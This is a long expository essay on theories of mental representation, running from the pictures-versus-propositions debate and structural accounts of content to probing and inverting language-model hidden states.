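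*Distinguishing theories of representation* (Hayes-Roth, 1978) identifies five fallacies in Anderson's argument, including the assumption that there is an invertible function between the states of rival theories. For pictures and propositions, Anderson had relied on the claim, which he called generally accepted, that propositions can represent any well-specified information. *Mapping The Mind* disputes this claim with a result from logic. If complete knowledge of an area is formalised in a logic whose proofs are finite chains of propositions, there are facts that the logic cannot prove.

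This result hardly applies to the arrays in computer models of imagery, because an array has finitely many cells and a separate proposition can state the value of each. A more serious difficulty is that theories of imagery often disagree about which information people keep. Propositional theorists argued that people store an interpretation of a scene and not its raw visual detail. Anderson and Bower, for example, asked how someone could remember that there was a lamp in a room without remembering anything about its appearance. A description can include a lamp and leave out its shape, but nobody could reconstruct a picture of the lamp from that description.

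Anderson replied that a theory with pictures can leave out the same information. The person might have stored the word "lamp" instead of a picture, or a picture of a typical lamp with a label marking its details as unreliable. He also sketched a memory of a chess position made of overlapping pictures, with links between them and labels such as "Knight attacks king". These additions make the two theories more nearly equivalent, but they give the pictures many of the features that made propositions attractive. Anderson answered that anyone who objected that the result was propositional would be conceding his point, because no difference would be left between the theories.

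### Whether imitation costs time

The number machine performs three operations for each turn, while the grid machine performs one. Anderson answered that the imitator might perform each operation faster. Too little was known about the brain to rule this out. A simpler process could also often produce the same result without any translation. For example, the number machine could use a table of 512 entries to replace 151 directly with 316.

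Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, discusses the distinction between weak and strong equivalence. Two procedures are weakly equivalent if they always give the same output for the same input. They are strongly equivalent if their intermediate states also correspond one to one and occur in the same order. In an example Buller takes from Owen Flanagan, a computer turns the numbers 1 to 6 into 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126. It might calculate (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) and add n, or calculate the same product and add 2n − n. Both methods always give the same output, but the computer goes through different states.

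By this definition, the grid and number machines are strongly equivalent if each turn counts as a single step, because their states correspond in every row of the table. If the conversions count as separate steps, the machines are only weakly equivalent. Anderson accepted that the distinction between two models becomes almost meaningless when their operations correspond in this way. To distinguish such models, a critic has to show that the smaller steps matter, usually by showing that they take time.

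Pylyshyn proposed a way to limit the choice of steps. If rotation is a basic operation of the mind, how it works depends on the nervous system, and a person's beliefs and goals should not affect it. If beliefs do affect it, rotation must consist of smaller processes that draw on knowledge. An imitator could no longer run at whatever speed the data required if a theory fixed the basic operations and their speeds in advance.

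The test is hard to apply, because people can choose when to respond. Kosslyn and colleagues discuss an experiment by Richman, Mitchell and Reznick in which participants imagined a map with two equally long roads, one labelled 80 miles and the other 20. Participants took longer to scan the 80-mile road. This shows that knowledge can affect scanning times, but not that it causes the effects of distance in other experiments. In their own studies, Kosslyn and colleagues separated the participants who had guessed that distance and time were important or had admitted to sometimes adjusting their responses. For these participants, time and distance were no more closely related than for the others.

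### Whether the imitation explains as much

Kosslyn and colleagues found Anderson's formal result uninteresting. They argued that anyone can add an operation and its inverse to a theory, which only makes it less economical. Anderson had anticipated this objection. His formula proves that an imitating process exists, but does not show that it is the simplest one. In his example, a propositional model describes the letter R by its line segments, their lengths, the angles between them and the direction of its main points from an axis. To rotate the letter, the formula requires the model to draw it, rotate the drawing and describe it again. But rotation changes only the angles that give the letter's orientation, so the model can change them directly.

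Kosslyn and colleagues replied that such a model does not need to rotate the letter. The description encodes the letter's orientation separately from the relations between its parts, so the model can compare the parts and ignore the orientation. A picture-like model has to turn the letter before matching it against an upright one, because shape and orientation are inseparable in the picture. This is a good reason to prefer the picture-like model for this task. They also argued that the rotation is gradual because an accurate match requires small steps. That explanation is weaker, because it depends on how accurately the mind can make a large step.

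Kosslyn and colleagues also proposed testing whether larger images take longer to rotate. Their computer model rotates an image by repeatedly going through a region of the array, moving the points a little each time. A larger image occupies more cells, so each small rotation takes longer. If every cell takes the same time, an image twice as wide and twice as high should take about four times as long to turn by the same angle. In Anderson's model, changing the angles takes the same time whatever size the letter is. Kosslyn and colleagues' preliminary data suggested an effect of size.

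Such an effect would count against Anderson's model as he described it, but not against every propositional model. A theorist could assume that the angles change more slowly for larger letters. Nothing else in the model would support that assumption, whereas in the array model the effect follows from the way rotation works.

### What timing, errors and transfer can show

Anderson was right that experiments test a representation and its processes together, but an experiment can still show that a particular combination is wrong. Kosslyn had found that people take longer to find a part of an imagined animal if they imagine the animal small. A propositional explanation was that people activate fewer items on a list of the animal's properties when they form a small image. If the most strongly associated properties come first on the list, people should find a cat's claws faster than its head, because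 claws are more strongly associated with cats. Without instructions to form an image, people did confirm faster that a cat has claws than that it has a head, but when they looked for the parts on an image, they found the head faster. This rules out the combination of a list ordered by association and a search that starts at the top. A propositional theorist could assume that the instruction to use an image reorders the list by the size of the parts, but would then need independent evidence for the reordering.

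Additional tasks leave less room for such adjustments. Suppose the grid machine turns a pattern in 1 second and reports whether the centre cell is dark in 0.1 seconds. The number machine can match the turning time if converting a number into a grid takes 0.3 seconds, turning the grid takes 0.4 and converting it back takes 0.3. But if it must also convert the number before checking the centre cell, that task will take more than 0.3 seconds. To match both times, it must either convert numbers in less than 0.1 seconds or check the centre cell without converting the number. Anderson's theorem guarantees that some set of processes will fit, but processes fitted to one task may not fit the next.

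Transfer of practice from one pattern to another gives a different kind of evidence. If practice at turning the letter T makes a machine faster at turning L, it probably uses one general procedure for both letters. If it turns L no faster, it may look up each pattern separately. Neither result would identify the format, because a machine with either format could use either method.

Errors are informative if the fault that causes them is known. If one cell of the grid fails, the machine gets one cell wrong. If the activation of the number machine's unit rises from 151 to 152, four cells change, because 151 is 010010111 in binary and 152 is 010011000. An observer who saw only the mistakes would have to guess the fault, and a defender of either format could assume whichever fault would produce them.

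### What Anderson conceded

Anderson accepted that parsimony might show how many formats there are. If the mind stores everything in one propositional format, similar laws should govern memory for pictures and for words. Consistent differences would count against the one-format theory, even though special assumptions could accommodate each one. But he doubted that this evidence would show which of two formats was pictorial and which was verbal.

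Anderson reached a similar position by considering efficiency. The programming language INTERLISP had lists for symbolic structures, arrays for information with dimensions, and strings for sequences. A programmer could represent an array as a list, but the program would run much more slowly. Anderson found it plausible that the mind also has three specialised formats. A system that imitated them with a single format might have to work more slowly on some kinds of material than it could.

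However, judging which format is efficient requires knowing the operations performed on it. Kosslyn and Pomerantz had argued that a map is better for checking whether three cities lie on a straight line, and a chart of distances is better for adding up the length of a journey. Anderson replied that the chart can also be used to check for a straight line, since three cities lie on one if two of the distances between them add up to the third. Someone with a string marked in miles could likewise measure the journey on the map. He also noted that the map and the chart are not quite equivalent, because the chart does not show which way is north.

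Buller is doubtful about efficiency for another reason. In an experiment by Sternberg, people saw a list of one to six digits and then said whether a particular digit had been on it. They took longer for longer lists, but the position of the digit made no difference. This suggests that they went through the whole list even after finding the digit. Doing so looks inefficient, but it may be faster than stopping to check for a match after every digit. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the mind uses the method that looks most efficient.

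### Observing and altering the inside

Anderson's argument assumes that internal states are hidden, and he accepted that physiological evidence could in principle change the conclusion. If researchers found a grid on the surface of the brain that matched a picture of an object, it would be unreasonable to deny that the brain contained such a grid. He thought no existing evidence came close to this. Studies had shown that the right half of the brain is better at spatial tasks and the left half at verbal ones, but both halves could still use propositions and differ only in the procedures they apply to them. Researchers have since studied mental rotation with brain scans, implanted electrodes and magnetic stimulation, but the mechanism is still in dispute, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

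Buller argues that even response times can favour one computational theory over another only if the kinds of state in the theory correspond to kinds of brain state. Without such a link, a theorist is free to decide how long each step takes. Observing the system's internal processes can supply the link, because a researcher can then time the steps separately.

Seeing the internal states may still not be enough to identify the format. If a computer stores the upside-down T as a grid, row by row, its memory contains 010010111. If it stores the number 151 in binary, its memory contains the same digits. The formats differ in what the computer does next, such as moving digits to new positions or looking up the number in a table. A researcher therefore has to observe the operations as well as the states.

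Altering the machines' internal states provides further evidence. Anderson's construction guarantees that the two machines respond in the same way to every stimulus, but not to every internal change. Reversing one cell of the grid changes one cell of the pattern, whereas raising the single unit's activation from 151 to 152 changes four. Because the experimenter makes the change, they no longer have to guess which fault caused the mistake. In an artificial neural network, researchers can record every activation and change any of them while the network is running.

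## From information carried to content

A researcher who can record and alter a system's internal states can find out which distinctions they preserve and which operations the system performs on them. This does not settle what the states represent about the world, because a representation usually carries more information than its content. For example, if a tailor writes "Dan: 180 cm" on a slip of paper, a reader can infer that the tailor had a pen, and a reader who knows that Ben is 170 cm tall can infer that Dan is taller than Ben. But the slip is only about Dan's height, and it is false if the tailor misread the tape.

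Carried information alone doesn't explain how a representation can be false. The rings in a tree stump carry information about the tree's age because a tree usually grows one ring a year. After several droughts, a tree may have fewer rings than years, and a forester who counts the rings will underestimate its age. But the error is the forester's. Nothing in the tree uses the rings as a record of its age, so they can't be a faulty record.

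Facchin's *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics* distinguishes what makes something a representation from what makes it represent one thing rather than another. The tree rings may not be a representation, but the slip of paper clearly is one, so the only question about it is which of the things a reader can infer from it are part of its content.

### Newman's objection

Preserved structure might supply a representation's content. A road map, for example, might represent a region because the two are isomorphic, meaning that the marks on the map stand in the same relations as the region's towns and roads. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised an objection to Bertrand Russell's claim that people can know only the structure of the external world. The same objection applies to any attempt to explain content by preserved structure.

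We can match three pebbles on a beach, p, q and r, with three people, Ada, Ben and Dan, in that order. Ada is 150 cm tall, Ben is 160 cm and Dan is 180 cm, so the relation "taller than" holds for exactly three ordered pairs: (Ben, Ada), (Dan, Ben) and (Dan, Ada). In mathematics, any set of ordered pairs counts as a relation. We can therefore define a relation S that holds only for (q, p), (r, q) and (r, p), without measuring the pebbles or even looking at them. One person is now taller than another exactly when S holds between their pebbles, so the matching is an isomorphism.

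The same method works for any other relation among the three people, such as who is older or who owes money to whom. It also works for each of the six ways of matching the pebbles with the people. If isomorphism were enough for content, the pebbles would represent all these facts at once, and so would any other three objects. Newman concluded that someone who knows only that the world has a certain structure, with no restriction on the relations, knows little more than how many things it contains.

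Isaac (2019), in *The Allegory of Isomorphism*, traces later versions of the argument to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. In one, Putnam divides a physical system's history into stretches and labels each with a state of some simple computing machine. He argues that, with suitable labels, every physical system implements every such machine. A parallel result concerns neural networks and the algorithms they are supposed to carry out.

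### Restricting the relations

Russell accepted the objection and replied in a letter that people perceive some relations directly, so they know more about those relations than their structure. Rudolf Carnap likewise relied on "natural" relations that people can experience. David Lewis, answering Putnam, held that some relations are objectively more natural than others and that only the more natural ones are eligible to give our words and theories their meaning. The relation S would fail this test because it is an arbitrary list of pairs.

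Requiring relations to be natural excludes S but not every unwanted isomorphism. "Heavier than" is a natural relation, and if the three pebbles have different weights, one of the six matchings will make it correspond to "taller than", even though the pebbles have nothing to do with Ada, Ben and Dan. The restriction can also exclude too much. A theatre's labels "short" and "tall" are useful to anyone choosing costumes, but the relation they preserve, "reaches 170 cm if the other person does", is hardly natural.

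Collins (2009), in *The Nature and Implementation of Representation in Biological Systems*, proposes that causal history determines what a representation refers to, while preserved structure determines what it represents about that thing. If Ada, Ben and Dan had each put down a pebble, the pebbles' histories would determine which of the six matchings to use. They would not determine a relation, however, because we could still define one relation among the pebbles that mirrors height and another that mirrors age. A causal account must therefore also restrict which relations count.

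Isaac's own reply is that claims of isomorphism outside mathematics are allegorical. An allegory has a second meaning beneath its surface story, and not every detail of the story matters to that meaning. A mathematician can prove that two exactly specified structures are isomorphic, but a psychologist who calls a mental image isomorphic to an object uses the mathematics as a guide when looking for elements and relations on both sides and a mechanism that connects them. Isaac thinks Newman and Putnam wrongly treated a detail of the mathematics, the freedom to define any relation one likes, as part of the psychological claim.

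Even in mathematics this freedom has limits. The positive fractions and the whole numbers are not isomorphic in their usual order, because there is always another fraction between any two fractions, but no whole number between 2 and 3. Someone could reorder the fractions to match the whole numbers, but that would not answer whether the usual orders match.

Isaac illustrates the point with David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work on the visual cortex of cats in the late 1950s. They knew that nerve fibres connect the eye to this part of the brain, so they expected its cells to correspond to something in the scene, but they did not know what. They recorded from single cells while showing the cats spots of light, dark spots and other images, without success. Then someone pushed a slide too far into the projector, a line moved across the screen, and a cell fired. The cells responded to edges moving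 at particular orientations. Hubel and Wiesel had to discover this correspondence and could not have obtained it by definition.

This is a good defence of research that looks for isomorphisms, and it deals with the pebble example, since no mechanism links the pebbles to the three people. But a mechanism can also produce a correspondence that has no use. A tree's growth links its rings to years quite reliably, yet the rings don't seem to be the tree's representation of its age. *Scientific representation* similarly argues that isomorphism is one common means of representing things in science, but isn't what representation consists in. Isomorphism is also symmetric, whereas a map can represent a region without the region representing the map.

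### Correspondences that a system exploits

In *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014), the philosopher Nicholas Shea argues that an isomorphism can help to fix content only if the system uses it. An isomorphism is exploitable if it meets two conditions. The system's processing must respond systematically to a relation among its vehicles (the physical states that carry content), and the corresponding relation in the world must matter to the system's tasks, which it may have acquired through evolution, learning or design. An exploitable isomorphism is exploited, and contributes to content, if it also explains how the system performs those tasks.

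Shea's main example is the place cells of the rat. Activity in one cell tends to activate cells for nearby places. While a rat is resting, its place cells sometimes fire in the order of a route it is about to take, and the evidence suggests that rats plan this way. In a simplified version, the rat runs through several sequences that lead to food and follows the one that finishes soonest. The rat's brain responds to the activation relation between cells, and nearness between places matters for getting food. The match between these two relations explains why the rat arrives by a short route. On Shea's account, activation of one cell by another therefore represents nearness.

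Vervet monkeys have one alarm call for eagles, another for leopards and a third for snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes, so we can use Newman's trick to define a relation among the calls that mirrors height. But a monkey that hears the eagle call reacts without comparing it with the others. Each call has a content because the monkeys use its link to a predator, while the relation among the calls has no content because they don't use it.

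The first condition also rules out some relations that are easy to see. Suppose a machine stores each letter as a number and rotates the letter by looking up its number in a table. The numbers have an order, but the machine treats each one separately, so their order represents nothing for it. Shea also requires the relation to exist independently of the system's reactions, so similar reactions to two numbers do not constitute a relation between them. Otherwise a theorist could again define relations at will, this time from the system's responses.

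Shea's conditions explain why making a map takes work. Under some mapping, the pebbles on a London parade ground corresponded to the towns and rivers of India before anyone surveyed the country. The surveyors produced something better, a map on which a relation people can easily see, the distance between two marks, corresponds to one they care about, the distance between two places.

### Content that nobody uses

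Robert Cummins described a driverless car that steers by a card with a slot in it. As the car moves, cogs on its rear axle pull the card past a pin in the slot. The pin turns the wheels toward whichever side of the card's centre the slot is on. If the card matches the turns of the track and the car starts in the right place, the car reaches the end without touching the sides. An engineer could also use the card to calculate the straight-line distance from the start of the track to the end, but no part of the car responds to that distance.

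Cummins and colleagues, in *Representation and unexploited content* (2006), call content of this kind unexploited, meaning that the representation has it but the system cannot currently use it. They argue that a theory of content must allow for unexploited content if it is to serve cognitive science. Their target is teleosemantics, a family of theories in which content depends on biological function, but the argument also challenges Shea's account, which ties content to the performance of tasks.

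Learning provides a reason to accept unexploited content. Suppose an animal has an internal map that it uses only to choose turns along familiar paths. One day it cuts across open ground and reaches the right place on its first attempt. A natural explanation is that the map already represented distances and directions, and the animal has now begun to use them. If the map acquired this content only through use, the content couldn't explain the first success. A defender of Shea can answer that the map already corresponded to these distances and directions, and that this correspondence explains the success whether or not we call it content.

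The disagreement is substantive because it affects what counts as an error. Suppose the internal map puts two places too far apart. If unexploited content exists, the map already misrepresents the distance between them. If content requires use, the map doesn't yet misrepresent anything, although its structure will mislead the animal once it starts taking shortcuts.

A paper map raises the same issue. Suppose some hikers use a map to decide which path to take at each junction. Four centimetres on the map stand for one kilometre, and the lake and the hut are twelve centimetres apart, so the map carries the information that they are three kilometres apart. But none of the hikers reads the scale, and they exploit only the connections between the paths. If they also choose the hut over the village because it looks half as far away, they exploit ratios of distances, but still not distances in kilometres,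 because the ratios would be the same at any scale.

The map represents distances in kilometres even though these hikers ignore them, because its printed scale is a public convention. A map with the wrong scale is faulty even if no hiker notices. An animal's brain contains no printed scale, so the claim that an internal map represents distances the animal never uses has to rest on the map's structure and causal history. The pebble example shows that structure alone does little to determine content.

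Suppose a machine stores each letter it is shown as a grid of cells, and copies the grid into a second block of memory that no later process reads. The copy has the same elements and spatial arrangement as the original, and an engineer could read the letter from either. On Shea's account, only the original represents the letter for the machine. Someone who accepts unexploited content can say that both do. But this example is less favourable to unexploited content than the shortcut, because the machine has no process that could learn to read the copy.

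A pattern can have content before any process has consulted it. A person may memorise a telephone number and never need it, and a theory that gave this memory no content would be hard to believe. Use-based theories can avoid this result by basing a pattern's content on how the system uses patterns of that kind. The person's memory stores the number in the same way as numbers the person does recall, and the person could recall this one too.

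### Doubts about structural representation

Philosophers call a set of vehicles a structural representation if a system uses the set's correspondence with some domain to perform a task. Many hope this notion will separate genuine representations from mere detectors such as thermostats. Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, doubts that it can.

His example is a cell in the hearing organ of a cricket that helps it escape from bats, which hunt with ultrasound. Suppose the cell is "on" when there is ultrasound and "off" when there isn't. It fires 50 times as fast when on, and the frequency of ultrasound is, say, 20,000 times that of the usual background noise. The mapping from the cell's two states to the two conditions therefore preserves a relation, and the cricket escapes because the states and conditions match. By a loose definition, this simple detector is a structural representation.

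The definition is loose because it lets a system qualify by using each state separately. Artiga considers a stricter definition, which requires the system to use the relations between the states as well. Someone who plans a journey from Paris to Berlin on a map relies on the distance between the two dots as well as on which city each dot stands for. The cricket does not use the ratio between its cell's firing rates, so the cell does not qualify under this definition.

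Artiga argues that this doesn't rescue the notion. Theorists can add further conditions, such as requiring the structure to be rich or the system to be able to use it when the target is absent. But each added condition raises the suspicion that it, rather than the preserved structure, explains the system's abilities. The mechanisms that meet all the conditions may also have too little in common to form a single scientific kind.

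In *Meaning from matching*, Mamak and Miłkowski (2025) defend structural similarity as a basis for content, but they too add a requirement. A typewriter responds to every keystroke whatever the words mean, so responding to a signal is not enough. A representational mechanism must also be able to evaluate its information, for example by comparing several sources and detecting that they conflict. This requirement gives a clear sense in which a system can treat a representation as wrong. It is also open to Artiga's suspicion, since the checking may explain more than the similarity does.

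Some of the confusion comes from the term "structural representation", which Facchin finds is used for at least four notions. In one, a single map-like vehicle resembles its target, and a system can exploit the resemblance, use the vehicle without contact with the target, and detect errors. In another, the steps of a computation mirror changes in the world, as when a shop's computer subtracts the goods sold from the goods in stock. A program can do this without containing anything like a map.

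Artiga's argument is strong against the claim that structural representations are a special and unusually clear kind of representation. It is much weaker against Shea's claim about content, which Artiga leaves aside. Even if place cells and cricket cells don't belong to a common kind, the rat uses a relation between its place cells to plan a route, and that use is a basis for saying what the relation represents.

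### Sensitivity, specificity, invariance and use

Neuroscientists also need to say when a brain response represents a feature of the world. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, sort the evidence for such claims into four kinds. Their example is a person who looks at apples and decides whether to eat them. The feature of interest, s, is whether an apple is ripe, r is a response in the person's brain, and n is some other feature, such as the colour of the packaging. Three of the measures use entropy and mutual information:

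- sensitivity = I(s;r) / H(s), the share of the uncertainty about ripeness that the response removes;
- specificity = I(s;r) / H(r), the share of the variation in the response that ripeness explains;
- invariance = 1 − I(n;r|s) / H(r|s), where I(n;r|s) is the information that packaging and response share once ripeness is known, and H(r|s) is the variation in the response that ripeness leaves unexplained.

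Each ranges from 0 to 1. The remaining dimension, functionality, is whether later processes use the information. No measure of statistical association can establish this.

Suppose half the apples are ripe, and half of the ripe apples and half of the unripe ones have red packaging, while the rest have green. Three responses each reveal without error whether an apple is ripe. The first has two levels and depends only on ripeness. The second has four levels, one for each combination of ripeness and packaging color. The third also has four levels, one for each combination of ripeness and a random fluctuation with two values.

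| What the response varies with | Sensitivity | Specificity | Invariance to packaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ripeness only | 1 | 1 | undefined (0/0), as no variation is left to explain |
| Ripeness and packaging | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Ripeness and random fluctuation | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

For someone who only wants to know whether an apple is ripe, the three responses are informationally equivalent. They differ in specificity and invariance because of what else they carry. A later stage of the brain could turn the response to ripeness and packaging into the response to ripeness alone by ignoring the packaging. This would raise specificity from 1/2 to 1 without adding information about ripeness. Pohl and colleagues describe a similar pattern in vision. Researchers can work out an object's category from responses in early visual areas, but responses in later areas are more specific to the category and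 vary less with the object's orientation.

Two responses that are equivalent in every respect have the same scores on all three measures, because translating one into the other only relabels its levels. They can still differ in functionality. Pohl and colleagues imagine that activity from the response to ripeness spills over into a neighbouring area that plays no part in the decision. If the spill-over is an exact copy, it predicts the person's choice as well as the original does. This copy resembles the machine's second block of memory.

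An experimenter can tell the original response from the copy by altering each one. Altering the original may lead the person to eat an unripe apple, whereas altering the copy has no effect. In an experiment of this kind, Salzman and colleagues stimulated neurons that respond most to one direction of motion, which biased reports of the perceived motion towards that direction.

The scores also depend on which features the researchers include. If every ripe apple in an experiment is red and every unripe one is green, a response to colour has a sensitivity of 1 to ripeness. If the experiment uses a variety whose colour is unrelated to ripeness, that sensitivity drops to 0. There is a real dispute of this sort about the parietal cortex, towards the top and back of the brain. Disrupting it impairs people's judgements of how many things they see, so its responses seem to be functional. But in one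 study, the number to which a group of cells responded most also depended on the size of the items, so the cells may represent a mixture of number and size.

Pohl and colleagues offer the framework as a way to organise evidence, not as a definition of representation. Being functional in their sense is also less demanding than exploiting a structure in Shea's sense. A rat could learn to pull a lever whenever the place cell for one corner of its cage fires. The cell could be sensitive to location, specific to it, invariant to smells and sounds, and functional. But the rat would be using only the link between one cell and one place, and its behaviour would not depend on how that cell is connected to other place cells.

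## What decoding shows about a neural network's activations

Researchers often study what a neural network represents by decoding its activations. They may, for example, train a probe, a small model that predicts from the activations whether a film review is favourable. If the probe also succeeds on new reviews, the activations carry information about the reviewer's opinion. For a language model, this result is not very informative, because the activations carry almost all the information about the text that the model is processing.

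A language model splits its prompt, the text it receives, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, which process the tokens layer by layer. In each layer, every token has a hidden state, a vector of activations that depends on that token and the ones before it. The model predicts the next token from the last token's final hidden state. Some operations in the network lose information about their immediate input. Normalisation, for example, rescales a vector and discards its original length. It therefore seems plausible that different prompts could produce the same final hidden state.

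### Different prompts have different hidden states

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that under certain conditions, all different prompts have different final hidden states at the last token with probability one. "Injective" means one-to-one. They assume a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length, and a network made of real-analytic functions, which can be described by a power series near every point. Many commonly used functions are real-analytic, but a function with a sharp corner is not. They also assume that the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, start at random values from a continuous distribution. Training must then consist of finitely many steps of gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the error.

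The proof starts with two different prompts, s and s′. Let r(s; θ) be the last token's final hidden state for prompt s when the parameters are θ, and define

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

This squared distance is zero exactly when the prompts collide. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, much as a curve has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by showing how to construct parameters that separate the two prompts. Randomly drawn parameters therefore have zero probability of making the prompts collide. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so this holds for all of them. Training doesn't change the result, because a step of gradient descent can stretch and bend a region of parameter space but can't flatten it into a set with no volume.

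The theorem allows deliberately built exceptions, such as a model that gives two tokens the same initial vector. It also concerns exact real numbers, whereas computers round. In the language model Llama-3.1-8B, a hidden state is 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, so it can take at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ values. Choosing one token from the model's vocabulary takes about 17 bits, so there are more prompts of 4,000 tokens than hidden states, and some of these prompts must share a hidden state. But nearly all prompts of this length are meaningless strings, so this count doesn't show that anyone will find two that do.

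Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions in several models by comparing the hidden states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs. They found no two closer than their threshold of 0.000001. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.62 in the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest hidden states and appended each vocabulary token to them in turn. For Gemma 3 1B, this gave 343 billion pairs, again without a collision. Rounding the models' parameters to eight or four bits also produced no collisions. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also reports no collisions for large sets of prompts in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, even with the activations rounded to eight bits.

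### Recovering the prompt

Nikolaou and colleagues also recover prompts from hidden states. A hidden state depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so their algorithm can work from left to right. It tries tokens in the first position until one reproduces the first hidden state, keeps that token, and moves on to the second position. It uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average, compared with over an hour when tokens were tried in random order. The algorithm also made no mistakes on two larger models with parameters rounded to four bits, where it tried less than 0.22 per cent of the vocabulary per token.

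Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, adjust a vector continuously until it reproduces the hidden state, and only then look for a real token near that vector. The method recovered 66.9 per cent of ten-token prompts exactly with 1,000 adjustments and 2,000 candidate tokens per position, and 97.5 per cent with 2,000 adjustments and 10,000 candidates. The hidden states therefore contained information that the smaller search had missed. Most errors involved common function words, whose vectors lie close to many others.

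Both methods need the hidden states at every position. In principle the last one is enough to recover the text, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for that case to future work. In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) trained a second network to reconstruct a text from the last token's final hidden state alone. For three pretrained language models, it recovered 35 to 40 per cent of the tokens in texts of 16 tokens, but only 5 to 6 per cent in texts of 512. Badger also trained small models to predict the next token. Recovery from their hidden states was 5.0 to 5.5 per cent at 512 tokens, hardly more than the 4.7 per cent from untrained models. A single vector can hold much more, since networks that Badger trained specifically to reproduce their input recovered more than 95 per cent of the tokens in 256-token texts.

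Badger concludes that language models retain little of their input, while Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that they retain all of it. These conclusions are compatible because they use different standards. Badger accepts that language models almost certainly give each text in a finite set its own hidden state, but calls a model invertible in practice only if someone can find the inverse within a computing limit, set at about 96 hours on one type of graphics processor. Without such a limit, one could run the model on every possible prompt and compare the hidden states. For prompts of 512 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, the number of possible prompts has more than 2,600 digits.

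### What an unlimited decoder could find

The theorem has a simple consequence for mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about one thing that comes from knowing another. Let X be the prompt, Z the hidden state and Y any property of interest. The prompt determines the hidden state because the network is deterministic, and the hidden state determines the prompt because the mapping is one-to-one. Knowing either is therefore as good as knowing the other, so H(Y|Z) = H(Y|X). Subtracting both sides from H(Y) gives

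I(Y;Z) = I(Y;X)

If the prompt determines Y, then H(Y|X) is zero, and the hidden state carries all the information about Y. A decoder of unlimited power could extract Y without error.

Suppose a prompt contains a 600-digit number that is the product of two primes. The number determines its smaller prime factor, so the hidden state carries full information about that factor, even if the model has done nothing to find it. Similarly, when a model gets an arithmetic problem wrong, its hidden state still carries full information about the right answer, because the problem determines it. The theorem also applies to a network with random parameters, so a network carries this information even before training.

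Nikolaou and colleagues see their result as "a sound foundation for causal and probing analyses". They argue that when a probe fails, the reason is not that the information is missing, and apart from the effects of rounding, they are right. A researcher whose probe can't tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones can't conclude that the model has discarded the difference, and should suspect the probe or the amount of training data. But the theorem also makes a probe's success less informative. The prompt's information was certain to be in the hidden state before anyone trained the probe, so success isn't new evidence that the information is there. The result also matters for privacy, because a company that stores hidden states is in effect storing its users' text.

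### From presence to extraction

A probe can show that a certain kind of decoder, trained on a certain number of examples, can extract a property from the activations. A simple example shows how much this depends on the kind of decoder. Let x and y be two cells of a grid, each 1 if dark and 0 if light, with all four combinations equally likely. The property is their exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one cell is dark.

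Let x and y each be 1 if the corresponding cell is dark and 0 if it is light. A linear probe computes ax + by and outputs "yes" if the result is greater than a threshold t. Outputting "yes" whenever only one cell is dark requires a > t and b > t. Outputting "no" when both are light requires t ≥ 0, and outputting "no" when both are dark requires a + b ≤ t. These conditions conflict, because the first two give a + b > 2t, and 2t is at least t when t ≥ 0. A linear probe can therefore be right in at most three of the four cases. A probe that can also multiply gets all four right by computing x + y − 2xy, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".

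In 2020 Yilun Xu and colleagues gave this dependence on the decoder a general measure, usable information. For a class V of permitted decoders, let H_V(Y|Z) be the lowest average uncertainty about Y that any decoder in V can reach from Z, and H_V(Y) the lowest it can reach without Z. The usable information is

I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z)

If V contains every possible decoder, the usable information equals the mutual information. In the example, the two cells together have one bit of mutual information with their exclusive-or. A linear probe that outputs probabilities can do no better than assign 50 per cent in every case, so the usable information for linear probes is zero. For probes that can multiply the two cells' values, it is one bit.

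Unlike mutual information, usable information can change under a one-to-one recoding. Suppose a layer keeps x but replaces y with z, the exclusive-or of x and y. No information is lost, because y can be recovered by taking the exclusive-or of x and z. A linear probe can now read the exclusive-or of x and y directly from z, but it can no longer extract y. The two layers are informationally equivalent but differ in format. A network can therefore make information easier to extract than it was in the prompt, although it can't add information about the prompt.

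The amount of training data matters too, because a powerful probe may learn a task by itself instead of finding the answer in the activations. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect this. To test a probe for parts of speech, for instance, a researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict those labels, which it can do only by memorising which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its selectivity. In the language model ELMo, probes for parts of speech were slightly more accurate on the first layer but much more selective on the second, so comparing the layers by accuracy alone would have been misleading.

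Recent experiments distinguish more directly between whether information is present and how easily it can be extracted. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, continued training a small language model, Pythia-160M, with the added goal that linear predictors could tell from its hidden states which of 64 chosen words a text contained. Dingeto then trained new probes and measured how often they ranked a text with a given word above a text without it, where chance is 50 per cent. They did so 97 to 99 per cent of the time, compared with 77 to 80 per cent for a model without the added goal, and the model predicted the next token almost as well as before. If the injectivity theorem applies to both models, their hidden states carry the same information about the text. The extra training changed how easily a linear probe can extract it.

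Dingeto also found that a probe can stop working while the information remains in the activations. After a model had trained for 1,500 more steps, old probes did little better than chance. A linear map with a constant shift, fitted between the old activations and the new ones, restored the probes' performance in all nine cases.

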